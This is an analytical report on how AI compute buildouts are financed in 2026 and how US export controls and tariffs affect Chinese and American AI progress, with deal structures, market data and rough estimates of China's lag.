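In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for this buildout.

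The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
3. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so that the debt roughly matches the equipment that secures it.
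4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. It then covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The lenders do not all take the same risk.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment after a default | Broadcom's support |
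|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the systems sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $12 billion and another $18 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would lose everything. The B lenders accepted this risk for an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest, which would cost $660 million a year on the $24 billion of A2 debt. Broadcom's promise could be saving at most that much on the A2 debt, because being repaid before the B lenders also makes the A2 lenders less concerned about risk.

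Investors also lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply their capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the debt pays 7.75 percent interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests lenders still worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

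Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors arranged much of the debt in this case before Anthropic's revenue surged, which is good evidence that they will lend against a developer's future revenue. It is weaker evidence that they will lend much larger sums. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, which could take up to $690 billion of debt for the chips alone at the same cost per gigawatt.

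### The case that capital is the limit

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, sponsored content published by The Information, argues the opposite. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centers could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which might require almost $7 trillion. Lenders worry that chips lose their value within about six years and that too much revenue comes from a few customers.

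The article features executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that have to raise this money themselves. Their comments don't fully support its title. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that capital markets would always finance contracts with customers with good enough credit. Lambda's Charles Fisher said the difficulty was partly timing, because customers appear faster than anyone can build for them.

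Both positions are compatible with the Anthropic deals. Money was available when an established company promised to absorb some of the losses, while a smaller cloud company without such a backer could struggle to raise money in the same year. The pace of frontier AI development depends on whether the leading developers can keep finding backers as their projects grow.

### What happened when markets fell

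The market falls of October and November 2026 tested investors' willingness to keep paying. After Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet published their third-quarter results, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion. The analyst Kyle Rodda attributed the autumn's sell-off to fears that AI was earning less than investors had hoped, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Yet the four companies planned to spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter, 12 percent more than they spent in the third.

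Anthropic also sold $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering ever, and the share price fell below the listing price at one point but later rose to 45 percent above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic had disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Only about $70 billion was due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. Its quarterly revenue had risen from $11.6 billion to $17 billion.

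OpenAI had more trouble. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. It had sought at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, four years of sales plus that reserve would come to $330 billion, less than half of the commitments. If revenue grew 50 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, the total would be about $740 billion, almost enough to cover the commitments but with nothing left for other expenses. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the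 year to August, so even 50 percent growth would be a large slowdown. Several quarters of flat revenue would make the commitments very hard to finance, though two flat months don't show that OpenAI will miss them.

Bryant wrote in October that borrowing was also becoming more expensive and lenders were growing choosier. Higher interest rates affect data center buildings more than chips, because loans for buildings last longer. If the rate rises from 5.75 to 8.5 percent, equal yearly payments increase by 8 percent on a five-year loan for chips and by 24 percent on a 20-year loan for a building. A developer with fast-growing revenue could probably afford either increase. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to finance a project at all, especially since companies that have never built a data center are responsible for almost half of the planned US capacity.

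### Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows how much support a very large project can need. OpenAI has leased the site for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the value of the first 4.25 gigawatts. In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for that part of the site.

If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia generally has to cover the difference between a building's guaranteed minimum value and what its owner can recover by selling it or finding another tenant, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). For example, if a building guaranteed at $10 billion sold for $6 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but might be unable to if it were insolvent.

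Nvidia first considered guaranteeing all 10 gigawatts of the planned campus, which could have cost it up to about $250 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent after news of the talks came out in July, and the companies went ahead with the project but reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns.

Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia supports customers who then buy its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied this but said the site could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). A more specific weakness is that OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, when other tenants would be hard to find and Nvidia's own sales would probably be falling.

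The guarantee is still untested because it covers only finished buildings, and the first should open in 2028. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had made no payments under its guarantees (Perera, 2026, *Who Pays First*). The deal supports Epoch AI's view that suppliers can help developers raise enormous sums. It also supports the view that capital is a limit, because lenders evidently wanted more than OpenAI's promise to pay rent.

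The evidence so far suggests that finance did not limit total compute in 2026, though it probably limited weaker companies. The market falls came too late to affect chips that companies had already ordered. If investors pull back, the effect will appear first in orders and construction starts, and in working compute a year or more later. According to S&P Global (2026), earlier investment cycles turned when the next project no longer earned more than its financing costs.

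### Rivalry as a reason to spend

Companies may keep spending even when they doubt that a project will pay off. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that the risk of investing too little is far greater for his company than the risk of investing too much. Suppose that missing a boom would cost a company four times as much as building data centers it didn't need. If p is the probability of a boom, building is the better choice when

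4 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 20 percent. The company would build even if it thought a boom was unlikely. If all its competitors reasoned the same way, they could together build more than customers wanted.

This helps explain why capital spending stayed on trend while free cash flow turned negative, but it does not guarantee that spending will continue. Bloomberg Intelligence's Kunjan Sobhani noted in July that data center companies had said they might slow spending if necessary. Investors had also become more selective by then. Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in a day after reporting fast cloud growth, while Meta's shares dropped almost 8 percent after it announced large spending commitments and a weak sales forecast.

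A cautious company can change course quickly, as Anthropic did. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk. Investors at first rewarded Anthropic's restraint, and Axios reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. At the time, OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centers by the end of the decade, according to Quartz (2026).

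By October, Anthropic's commitments exceeded the $750 billion later reported for OpenAI, though the two totals may cover different periods. Unmet demand was probably a bigger reason for Anthropic's expansion than rivalry. Its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, according to You and Bye, and it could not serve all its customers.

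### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer can also slow public progress by withholding a model, even if its research continues at the same pace. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

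The effect on public progress depends on whether the delay keeps growing. Suppose the best internal model improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent rate for public models. If every developer began holding its models back for an extra six months, the public frontier would stand still for six months and then rise at 14 points a year again, 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If the delay grew by three months every year, the public frontier would rise by only

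14 × (1 − 3/12) = 10.5

points a year, even though research had not slowed at all.

One company acting alone would make less difference. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 164, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had not released Astra, the best public model would have scored 2 points lower, a difference of less than two months of progress.

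Holding models back could eventually slow development too, because developers need revenue to pay for compute. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September and stalled after the less popular GPT-6.2, so customers react to new models within weeks. In the short run, though, internal progress might speed up, because a developer that served fewer customers could use more of its chips for research, and its staff could still use the best model in their own work. Outsiders would then see spending and compute rise while public models improved slowly, and they could wrongly conclude that more compute had stopped helping when developers were actually withholding their best models.

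## Have export controls on chips slowed AI in China?

China is the best test of whether trade policy affects AI. It has plenty of electricity and capable developers, but its companies can't freely buy the best chips. It is hard to separate the effect of US export controls from two other causes of China's chip shortage, Beijing's own limits on imports and the smaller budgets of Chinese companies.

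### How the controls developed

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The aim, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations study *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted the tools for making advanced chips, since a ban on chips alone would matter less if China could make its own.

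The first rules restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with a limit on performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the controls to more tools and countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the next large expansion, in December 2024, which covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

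A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for companies that manufacture and package chips for others. McGuire reports that, despite the earlier rules, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

Policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It promised new licenses in July, but Beijing then barred China's biggest technology companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, according to SoylentNews. In September BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. It suspended that rule in November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Herbert Smith Freehills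 Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025).

### The H200 episode

In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting out American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

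BIS set the conditions for Nvidia's chip sales to China in January 2026. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, and the sales couldn't reduce the supply for American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, which let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly preparing to order more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but they also needed Beijing's permission, and it was unclear whether they had it. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reported that Beijing had given full approval and that Nvidia was restarting production. Two months later, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered a single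 chip. Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but they had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

Beijing likely did this because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones in August. By then each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* added that most had to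 stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia probably had not yet counted most of those 600,000 as sales, because $2.4 billion for all of them would be only $4,000 per chip.

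On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Beijing's import policy therefore kept out about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's expected output for the year, and US controls did not cause that part of the shortage.

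McGuire argued that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic for getting better chips. When the United States offered better chips, Beijing kept most of them out too. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry, which fits that response.

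### Power, chips and money

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025 (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*), but the United States is far ahead in almost everything else that AI needs. The table combines Epoch AI's chip estimates, spending figures from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), and a comparison of training compute by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as reported by ServerNews.

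| Measure | United States | China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training AI | | | About 16× |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 3.9× |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26× |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of operations per second | 13.5 (Nvidia B300) | 2 (Huawei Ascend 950) | 6.8× |
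| Large cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5× |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23× |

The controls explain much of the gap in chips. They keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes Huawei's chips with older equipment. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that only 26 percent of the chips SMIC makes with 7-nanometer technology work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

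Huawei's newest chip is weaker than its last one, which is some of the clearest evidence that export controls changed what China can build. On paper, the Ascend 910C, from 2025, is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the newer Ascend 950 to about half of one. Many of the dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because fewer of them would have defects.

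Memory limits the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will make its 1.5 million chips in 2026 as follows:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

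Chinese companies have much more compute than Huawei's chips provide, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. IFP puts their total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

A large Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows why extra electricity has not made up for a shortage of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's computing capacity from satellite images and public documents.

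Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building's computers can draw. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones had four buildings with capacity for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this figure was fairly close to the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

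Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that three of the buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs provide nearly all of the computing power:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the xAI site in Tennessee, though the uncertainty about Horinger alone would allow anything from 3 to 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

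According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the three buildings draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Stargate's Abilene site, with 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, needs 0.8 kilowatts for each. Huawei's chips therefore use about 2.6 times as much electricity for the same computing power.

China can easily supply the electricity its AI chips need. If they drew power at the same rate as those at Horinger, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would use about 1.8 gigawatts, less than New Carlisle and Colossus 2 combined. A shortage of chips limits China's compute, so more power plants would add almost nothing to it at present. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap, but that would require many more chips.

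The world's largest AI data center reached Horinger's present size in August 2024, so Horinger is about two years behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest American sites will probably have several million.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centers are. The models trail by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IFP estimates a lag of 6.5 months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

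The lag falls when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and then grows until the next one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind in July 2026. If no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3 by early December, the lag would have grown to nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. It's too early to say whether the gap has started to widen or the next release will close it again.

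A single figure also hides differences between abilities. Heffernan reports that a joint US and UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly worse than the latest American models at cybersecurity tasks. The estimates all compare public models, so they exclude the stronger ones that American developers keep internal.

### Why a 16-fold compute gap leaves a short lag

A 16-fold gap sounds enormous, but the frontier moves so fast that it soon passes any fixed level of compute. Suppose effective compute, which counts both chips and methods, grows tenfold a year at the frontier. If Chinese developers had equally good methods and a sixteenth of the compute, they would be behind by

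ln 16 / ln 10 ≈ 1.2 years

or about 14 months. IFP's own analysis gives about 13. The actual lag is only half as long, so Chinese developers must be making up the rest in some other way.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. They can avoid spending compute on failed experiments by using methods that American labs have already shown to work. They can also train on the same specialized datasets and practice tasks as American labs, at lower cost. Blog posts, conversations and espionage spread other ideas.

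Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the most important shortcut. CNAS (2026) points out that American data centers produce those outputs, so Chinese developers can save their own chips for other work. Once one developer has trained a better model this way, other Chinese developers can learn from that model instead of an American one. IFP thinks distillation makes up for roughly half of the lag that the compute gap would otherwise cause. China has rejected American accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously.

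Smuggling also helps China get chips despite the controls. Huang told the Senate on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and described "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its final customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. Two bills to tighten the controls have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

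Renting was simpler because it was legal. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the old rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Some of that training may have happened abroad. IFP estimates that the computing power China rents abroad will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's expected total of 8.8 million.

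A US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. Repeating Grok 4's training run on 750 H100s would take 37 years. A company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, but that would be much less useful for a large training run.

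If the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China's compute would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 8.8 million, growing 1.3-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The world's total has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. The real effect will probably be smaller, because enforcement is difficult and some data centers that already serve Chinese companies may get licenses. Those data centers must get one within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face restrictions on future exports.

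Because of these shortcuts, the controls could have a large effect on what China can do alone but a much smaller one on the lag that benchmarks measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that without the American inputs they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

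### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones. Investors focused on DeepSeek's claim that training had cost only about $6 million. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

The $6 million was the estimated cost of renting chips for the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It left out staff and earlier experiments, so it covered less than many people assumed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States did not ban their export to China until October 2023.

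Critics see DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed. Some, including John Villasenor of Brookings, argue that it even shows scarcity pushed Chinese engineers toward more efficient methods. Supporters reply that DeepSeek succeeded with American chips acquired before the loophole closed. They also note that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2.

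Both sides can be partly right, since a shortage can lead a company to better methods and still leave it worse off. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on many more chips. The supporters' point about chips is stronger than the critics' point about cost because it explains how DeepSeek trained its model despite the controls.

One model is a poor test of the effect of export controls. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can still concentrate them on one good model, but it then has fewer left for experiments, other developers and serving users.

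The Chinese company Meituan has said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips had the same rated performance as Huawei's 910C, the cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine months, while the Abilene data center could do it in ten days. China can probably train large models on its own chips, but each attempt takes up scarce hardware for much longer.

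The true gap is wider than this comparison suggests. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100 in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

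### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from a high of 95 percent to almost nothing, which leaves a large market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. Chinese regulators have told new data centers that receive state money to use only domestic chips. In Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive describes customers growing comfortable with local suppliers and developers becoming tied to Chinese software. Geopolitechs also quotes a Financial Times report that Huawei had three chip factories under construction.

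China has made some real progress in producing its own AI chips and memory. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in Nvidia's H200. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

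So far, though, the new demand has not produced much compute. Huawei nearly doubled its chip output in 2026 but will still make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year. McGuire had expected 1 million, or 2 million on very aggressive assumptions, and even 2 million would have given Huawei only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire also calculated that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

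The ban on chips helps Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers, but the bans on tools and memory make it harder to supply those customers. For the next few years, the harm is clearly larger than the benefit. By the 2030s, the benefit could matter more if revenue from guaranteed demand pays for Chinese versions of the tools that SMIC can't import. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

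A different objection is that controls on training compute restrict the wrong thing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can use open models, which take less compute to deploy, throughout its factories. The factories then produce data for improving industrial AI, a process that depends less and less on access to the best chips. If that is right, the controls could keep Chinese developers behind at the frontier without stopping China from benefiting greatly from AI.

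### What China might have built without controls

Nobody can observe how AI in China would have developed with free access to chips, and there is no good baseline from before the controls. Epoch AI's figures for China's lag start in 2023, after the first controls, so they can't show whether the lag grew when the controls began.

Judging by China's past share of Nvidia's sales, the controls have greatly reduced the country's supply of AI chips. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. A 20 percent share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as many as IFP estimates Chinese companies now have from all sources combined.

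But Chinese companies might not have been able to pay for so many chips. The chips would cost about $74 billion, assuming a price of $40,000 for a B300, which matches about 2.5 H100s. That is 72 percent of what the four largest Chinese cloud companies are spending on everything in 2026, and it does not include buildings, power equipment or networks.

Lack of money is the main rival explanation for the gap. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs, especially startups, to both export controls and limited capital. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because most of them give away their best models.

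The spending figures allow a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. American cloud companies spend 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones. If both could buy the same chips at the same prices, the compute gap would be about 7.5-fold instead of 16-fold, and the lag before any shortcuts would be

ln 7.5 / ln 10 ≈ 0.9 years

That is 10 or 11 months, compared with 14, so the controls would account for only about four months. The estimate is crude because it compares one year's spending with compute that companies built up over several years.

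It also treats the spending gap as independent of the controls, which McGuire disputes. He argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips to fill their data centers. If that explains the whole gap, the controls account for all 14 months. The recent evidence is mixed. McGuire cited a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese companies' spending would stay largely flat through 2027, but some analysts put the growth in that spending above 80 percent in 2026, slightly faster than for American companies. Chinese companies evidently found things to buy despite the controls, although higher prices for scarce chips could explain part of the increase.

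Revenue also depends partly on the controls. A developer without enough chips can't serve many customers, so it earns less and has less to spend on chips. Some of the revenue gap would remain even with free trade, since ChatGPT has many more users than any Chinese chatbot and American businesses pay more for software. The controls therefore probably account for well over four months of the underlying lag, but not all of it. Shortcuts such as distillation then reduce the visible lag to about half of the underlying one.

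Companies with a stake in the controls tend to present their effect as more certain than this. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls and keeps its lead. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and China catches up. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, has argued that the controls mainly help its competitors.

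The controls have probably had little effect on the pace of frontier AI, and may even have sped it up slightly. Memory and advanced wafers are scarce, so chips that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers. If China had bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, those customers would have had a fifth less. At the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, they would have made up the difference in about three months. That delay is an upper limit, because Nvidia and its suppliers would have planned for more production if they had expected to keep their Chinese customers.

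The November rule on rented chips could provide better evidence, because it may remove a large source of compute within a few months. If the controls matter as much as their supporters believe, Chinese models should fall further behind in late 2027, once developers have used up the benefit of compute they rented earlier. But American companies are also trying to stop distillation, so it would be unclear whether a longer lag came from the rule or from those efforts.

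## Do tariffs and other trade rules change the pace?

Trade rules also affect the leading American developers and countries friendly to the United States. In 2026 the main US chip tariff did not apply to most of the hardware that developers import for large data centers, but other tariffs raised the cost of transformers and other power equipment.

### The tariffs of late 2026

Since January 15, 2026, the United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips and products that contain them. The legal basis is Section 232, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers only chips within one of two narrow ranges of computing power and memory speed, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Buchwald and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* that it applies to Nvidia's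 H200 and AMD's MI325X. It does not cover Nvidia's newer GB200, which can read 8 terabytes a second from memory, because the two ranges end at 5 and 6.2.

Even the covered chips are exempt if they go to a US data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Other exemptions apply to research, repairs, public agencies and startups with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) credits the data center exemption with letting US$143 billion of computer processing units enter almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The tariff's narrow ranges probably contributed at least as much, because they leave out Nvidia's whole Blackwell generation.

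The tariff targets chips that will not stay in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. In practice, these are mostly H200s bound for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share of those sales when the chips enter the country.

In February the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration has since been rebuilding them under Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination* (2026) describes both rounds, and the table lists them with the chip and metals tariffs.

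| Imports | Rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200, MI325X and similar chips | 25% | In force, with exemptions |
| Steel, aluminum and copper products | 50% | In force |
| Goods made largely of those metals | 25% | In force |
| Certain electrical grid equipment | 15% | In force through 2027 |
| Many goods from most trading partners | 10% to 12.5% | In force since July |
| Many goods from 14 economies | 15% to 35%, including the July duties | Proposed |

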